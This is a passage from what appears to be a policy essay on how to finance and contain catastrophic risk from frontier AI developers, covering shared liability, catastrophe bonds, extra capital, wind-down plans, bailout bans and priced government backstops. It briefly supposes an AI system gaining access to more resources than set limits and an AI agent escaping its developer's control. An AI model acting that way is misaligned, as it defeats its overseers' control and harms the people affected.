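Victims receive $960 billion instead of $300 billion. The rivals also have a reason to watch the firm. A $200 million precaution that halved the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.05% would save the firm only $150 million, so the firm would turn it down on its own. It would also save the four rivals $330 million a year between them, and Rival A alone $140 million, so they could profitably pay the missing $50 million, though each would prefer that another rival paid. Friedman expects them to cooperate through safety agreements, shared research or a joint insurer, and suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law.

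The scheme does not weaken the firm's incentive to be careful, because the firm has to use up its own money before anyone else pays. But Friedman isn't sure that the firm should always have to go bankrupt first. It might be close to an important safety discovery, and after a bankruptcy its staff and technology could end up with a less scrupulous company or a foreign adversary. The rivals could instead lend the firm whatever it owes above a fixed sum. They would need to charge interest, or the firm would be treated as leniently as TEPCO was.

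The comparison with banks is weakest on the number of firms. The FDIC could spread its charge over more than a hundred banking groups. In the example, one accident bankrupts two of five developers and leaves the other three with 16% to 30% of what they could have paid. No healthy rival could easily buy the failed firms, and Acharya and Yorulmazer expect a government to give in and rescue them in that situation. Sharing liability could therefore make a rescue of the industry more likely. A yearly limit on payments, like the one for nuclear operators, would protect the rivals but make victims wait.

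Friedman's suggested formula also measures size better than care. A developer that doubled its safety testing would owe the same share as before.

Trout doubts that making competitors share the cost of an accident afterward is enough to make them police one another. American nuclear operators have had to share the cost of large accidents since 1975, but they formed a mutual insurer and an effective safety body only after Three Mile Island in 1979. Trout would instead require the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes. A subsidiary that insured only its parent would not satisfy the requirement. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects the market to refuse to provide much more than $500 million of cover. The government would therefore encourage developers to insure one another, and threaten that if they did not, it would make insurance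 companies cover them jointly at a higher price. A $2 billion policy would cover little of the damage from a catastrophe, but it would create an insurer with a strong reason to inspect its members.

Friedman's scheme also needs courts to hold the first firm liable. Illinois's SB 3444 would have left no liability to share in many cases. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model state bill from the Future of Life Institute, would instead make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

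### Bonds that pay out after a catastrophe

The AI proposal closest to banks' loss-absorbing debt is a catastrophe bond, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes a version in which investors give their money to a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets, and the AI developer pays them a yearly coupon. If a defined AI disaster happens, some or all of the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it.

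Investors in such bonds want much more than their average loss:

**coupon = expected yearly loss + (risk multiple × expected yearly loss)**

AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. The market might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, but even $5 billion would cover only 0.5% of the harm in the example.

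A bail-in imposes losses on the people who financed the bank but supplies no cash. A catastrophe bond supplies cash to help pay the developer's bill, but like other insurance, it encourages carelessness unless careful firms pay less for it.

AI Frontiers therefore proposes tying part of the coupon to an independent safety index. This would have little effect at first, because a developer with $100 million of cover would pay only $4 million a year more at 14% than at 10%. With $1 billion of cover, the difference would be $40 million a year, a third of the $120 million that the precaution costs in the original example.

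The contract would also have to define what counts as a disaster. Waiting for a court to award damages would make the payout accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would release the money sooner, but the payout might not match the harm done. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses would avoid disputes over who was responsible, but it would make careful developers help pay for losses caused by others. One compromise would set the money aside when the measurable event occurred and pay it out once a court had confirmed liability.

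Investors may also find these bonds less attractive than hurricane bonds. A hurricane rarely moves the stock market, but an AI disaster would probably make technology shares fall sharply, so investors would lose money on the bonds and their other holdings at the same time.

A rule closer to those for banks would require developers to issue long-term bonds that convert into shares after a catastrophe. When the hypothetical firm's lenders were sure of a rescue, the firm had only its $200 billion of equity at stake and refused the $120 million precaution. If $50 billion of its debt were bonds that nobody expected the state to rescue, it would have $250 billion at stake and would buy the precaution. But the bonds would need a trigger for conversion, and a court might take years to establish the damages.

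### Extra capital and a measure of potential harm

Replacing the same $50 billion of debt with shareholders' money would have the same effect on the firm's decision, without needing a trigger. It would work differently from a capital surcharge at a bank, where more capital makes failure less likely. More capital would make a developer less likely to release a dangerous model only because its shareholders would have more to lose. Victims could also collect more.

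A badly timed requirement could even reduce safety. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a firm's behaviour depends on what is most likely to bankrupt it. A firm mainly threatened by an accident may take more care than society needs, but one mainly threatened by poor profits takes even less care than judgment-proofness alone would predict, because spending on safety brings bankruptcy closer. Evans and Gilpatric favour minimum asset requirements, but Trout objects that having to meet a minimum adds to a firm's financial distress. Studies of other industries have found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms with low profit margins. A regulator would therefore do better to raise requirements while investors are eager to fund AI than after they have lost interest.

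The surcharge is also harder to set because an AI developer can harm others in two different ways, by stopping service to its customers or by releasing a model that causes a catastrophe.

Regulators could estimate dependence on a developer from how many hospitals, banks and government departments used its models and how quickly they could switch. The Pentagon moved most of its AI work away from Anthropic within months, which suggests that some large customers are less dependent than they look. To assess the risk of catastrophic harm, regulators would need tests of what a model could do if misused or out of control. AI Frontiers names several organisations whose work could feed into its safety index, including METR and Apollo Research, which test advanced models, the British government's AI institute, and AVERI, which was set up to advance AI auditing.

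But that index would mainly measure how well developers manage their risks, whereas a bank-style surcharge depends on how bad a failure could be. A developer might have excellent safeguards around a model that could help someone design a pathogen. The regulator would need to know both how dangerous the model was and how likely the safeguards were to fail. Computing power and revenue would be easier to measure but would be poor guides to either.

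### Winding down an AI developer

Large US banks have to write plans for their own failure. In its 2026 report *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, argues that AI companies can rely on ordinary bankruptcy because, unlike banks, they do not hold the money people use to pay their bills.

The argument is convincing for most commercial failures. (The institute also argues that AI has little strategic or economic importance, which is hard to maintain in late 2026, but its case for bankruptcy doesn't depend on this.) Still, a bankruptcy court is mainly concerned with creditors. A wind-down plan for a frontier AI firm would also have to protect other things:

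- **Customers' services.** The models need electricity and computing power every day, and suppliers may be able to cancel. If a service cost $2 billion a month to run, giving customers six months to switch would take $12 billion, less whatever they continued to pay.
- **Model weights.** These are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy could run it without the developer's safeguards. Creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder. A plan could restrict who may buy them and pay for their security until the sale.
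- **Safety staff.** They know how to monitor the models, but they can resign and they bring in no revenue. The Open Markets Institute observes that after takeovers, companies first dismiss support staff such as the engineers who keep cloud services running. A plan could reserve money to retain the safety team.

After a catastrophe, the safest course might be to shut the model down. But the model could be the firm's most valuable asset, which would give creditors a strong reason to oppose a shutdown, so regulators would need the legal power to overrule them.

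The Open Markets Institute also wants to stop the technology giants from buying OpenAI, Anthropic or smaller data-centre companies cheaply in a crash. That would protect competition, but it would exclude the buyers best able to keep the services running. Without those buyers, a government would find it harder to refuse a rescue.

The institute also mentions "speed bankruptcy" for banks, in which a failed firm passes immediately from its shareholders to its creditors. An AI developer could keep operating under this procedure without waiting for a buyer. But some of its largest creditors might be the cloud companies that supply its computing power, so they could end up owning it anyway.

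### Forbidding a rescue

Some campaigners want the government to rule out a rescue in advance. *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (West, 2026) urged the Senate Banking Committee in June to investigate federal support for AI and stop a bailout that has "arguably already begun". West co-directs the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. The testimony's examples include a $1 billion federal loan to restart a Three Mile Island reactor that will power Microsoft's data centres, and federal land for new data centres.

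AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* defines a bailout as support to prevent a company or industry from collapsing. Most of these measures are therefore subsidies, not bailouts, since Microsoft was not about to collapse. The institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* is less absolute. Its conditions include a cap on executive pay at data-centre businesses with federal investment, which would limit each executive to $5 million a year until stronger regulations were in place.

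The Open Markets Institute recommends letting failing AI companies fail and helping workers, pensioners and electricity customers instead. On 20 November 2026, the Revolving Door Project renewed its call for Democrats to reject public money for the industry's financial troubles "under any circumstances". Its staff had made the political case for refusing in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026), published in The American Prospect in August. They cite a poll in which 47% of Americans wrongly thought the 2008 bank bailout had begun under President Obama. If voters blame politicians even for rescues that began under a predecessor, politicians have a selfish reason to keep a promise not to rescue anyone.

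A legal ban on rescuing frontier AI firms might resemble the No Bailout for Crypto Act, which Senator Dick Durbin and five colleagues introduced in March 2026. The bill would forbid federal agencies from giving cryptocurrency businesses financial help to prevent their failure. It would also bar these businesses from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending programmes and the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund, but the Fed could still lend to ordinary banks.

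Drafters of a ban on financial assistance to AI firms would have to decide whether it covered data-centre companies and their lenders, which might need help before the developers did. The ban could also miss indirect help. The Open Markets Institute uses the legal scholar Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as relief from taxes or other legal obligations. A ban on financial assistance would not necessarily stop Congress from excusing a developer from paying damages.

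Congress could also repeal the ban. It took 11 days to pass the airline rescue after the attacks of September 2001, and an AI developer that ran out of money slowly would have time to lobby for a repeal. Chari and Kehoe's argument suggests that lenders would foresee one.

Still, a ban on rescues could do some good even if Congress could lift it. Officials protected Silicon Valley Bank's depositors over a weekend because the law already let them, but under a ban they would have to ask Congress first. If the hypothetical firm thought a rescue of all its investors was 40% likely, it would have $180 billion at stake and would refuse the $120 million precaution. If a ban cut that chance to 15%, the firm would have $255 billion at stake and would buy the precaution.

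### Charging for the guarantee

Trout takes the opposite view, that the government should openly promise protection and charge for it. Trout points out that private insurers provided more cover against nuclear accidents and terrorism once they had a predictable government backstop. Trout and colleagues add that an AI backstop would protect developers against insurers suddenly withdrawing cover.

Suppose the government agreed to pay the $700 billion of harm that the hypothetical firm could not. With a 0.1% yearly chance of disaster, a fair fee would be $700 million a year. If the fee were flat, halving the risk would save the firm only the $150 million a year that comes from protecting its own investors. If the government halved the fee as well, the firm would save another $350 million, for a total of $500 million, which equals the benefit to society.

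The argument for a priced backstop therefore depends on whether the government can tell careful firms from careless ones. If experts could say only that the yearly risk was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the fair fee could be anything from $70 million to $7 billion. Trout acknowledges that governments price such risks badly. Congress eventually phased out the government's nuclear indemnity and made operators share more of the risk instead. Trout expects the worst moral hazard from compensation funds like the one for American oil spills, which relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel.

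Trout would return the fees to the industry to fund research that reduces the risks. The government would match developers' contributions, using a formula that favours projects supported by many developers.

A ban and a priced backstop are partly compatible, because the campaigners mostly worry about commercial failure and Trout mostly worries about catastrophe. A government could forbid any rescue of investors and sell insurance that paid only victims. Extending that insurance to lenders would recreate the cheap borrowing that helped the Landesbanken take more risk.

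### When the harm is more than the industry can pay

The tools differ most in the size and kind of failure they can handle:

| Tool | Commercial failure | Catastrophe the industry can pay for | Harm beyond the industry's means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared residual liability | Does not apply | Pays victims and gives rivals a reason to watch | Bankrupts every developer and leaves most harm unpaid |
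| Catastrophe bonds | Do not apply | Cover a small part | Cover almost nothing |
| Extra capital | Absorbs losses | Gives owners more to lose | Cannot put more at stake than the firm is worth |
| Wind-down plan | Keeps services running | Helps if the model is safe to run | May find no healthy buyer |
| Ban on rescue | Leaves losses with investors, if Congress keeps it | Same, but victims need separate help | Congress may well repeal it |
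| Priced backstop for victims | Does not apply | Pays victims, and can reward care | Can still reward care, but the state may be unable to pay |

Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The five developers in the example could together pay $1.14 trillion, about 7% of that, and all five would go bankrupt. Even the federal government would struggle to pay the rest. A harm that threatened humanity's survival might leave nobody to compensate.

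For harm on this scale, a financial incentive has to work before the harm occurs. A yearly fee could do this even if nobody could ever pay the claim, because a developer would save money each year by reducing the risk. Trout contrasts this with Gabriel Weil's proposal that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents related to an uninsurable disaster. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and did $1 billion of damage, and a court judged that the same lapse had carried a 1% chance of $1 trillion of harm, the court might add $10 billion to the award. Trout thinks an accurately priced government programme would involve less litigation and show developers more clearly which risks to reduce. Weil's approach also requires a smaller accident first, and some disasters might happen without one.
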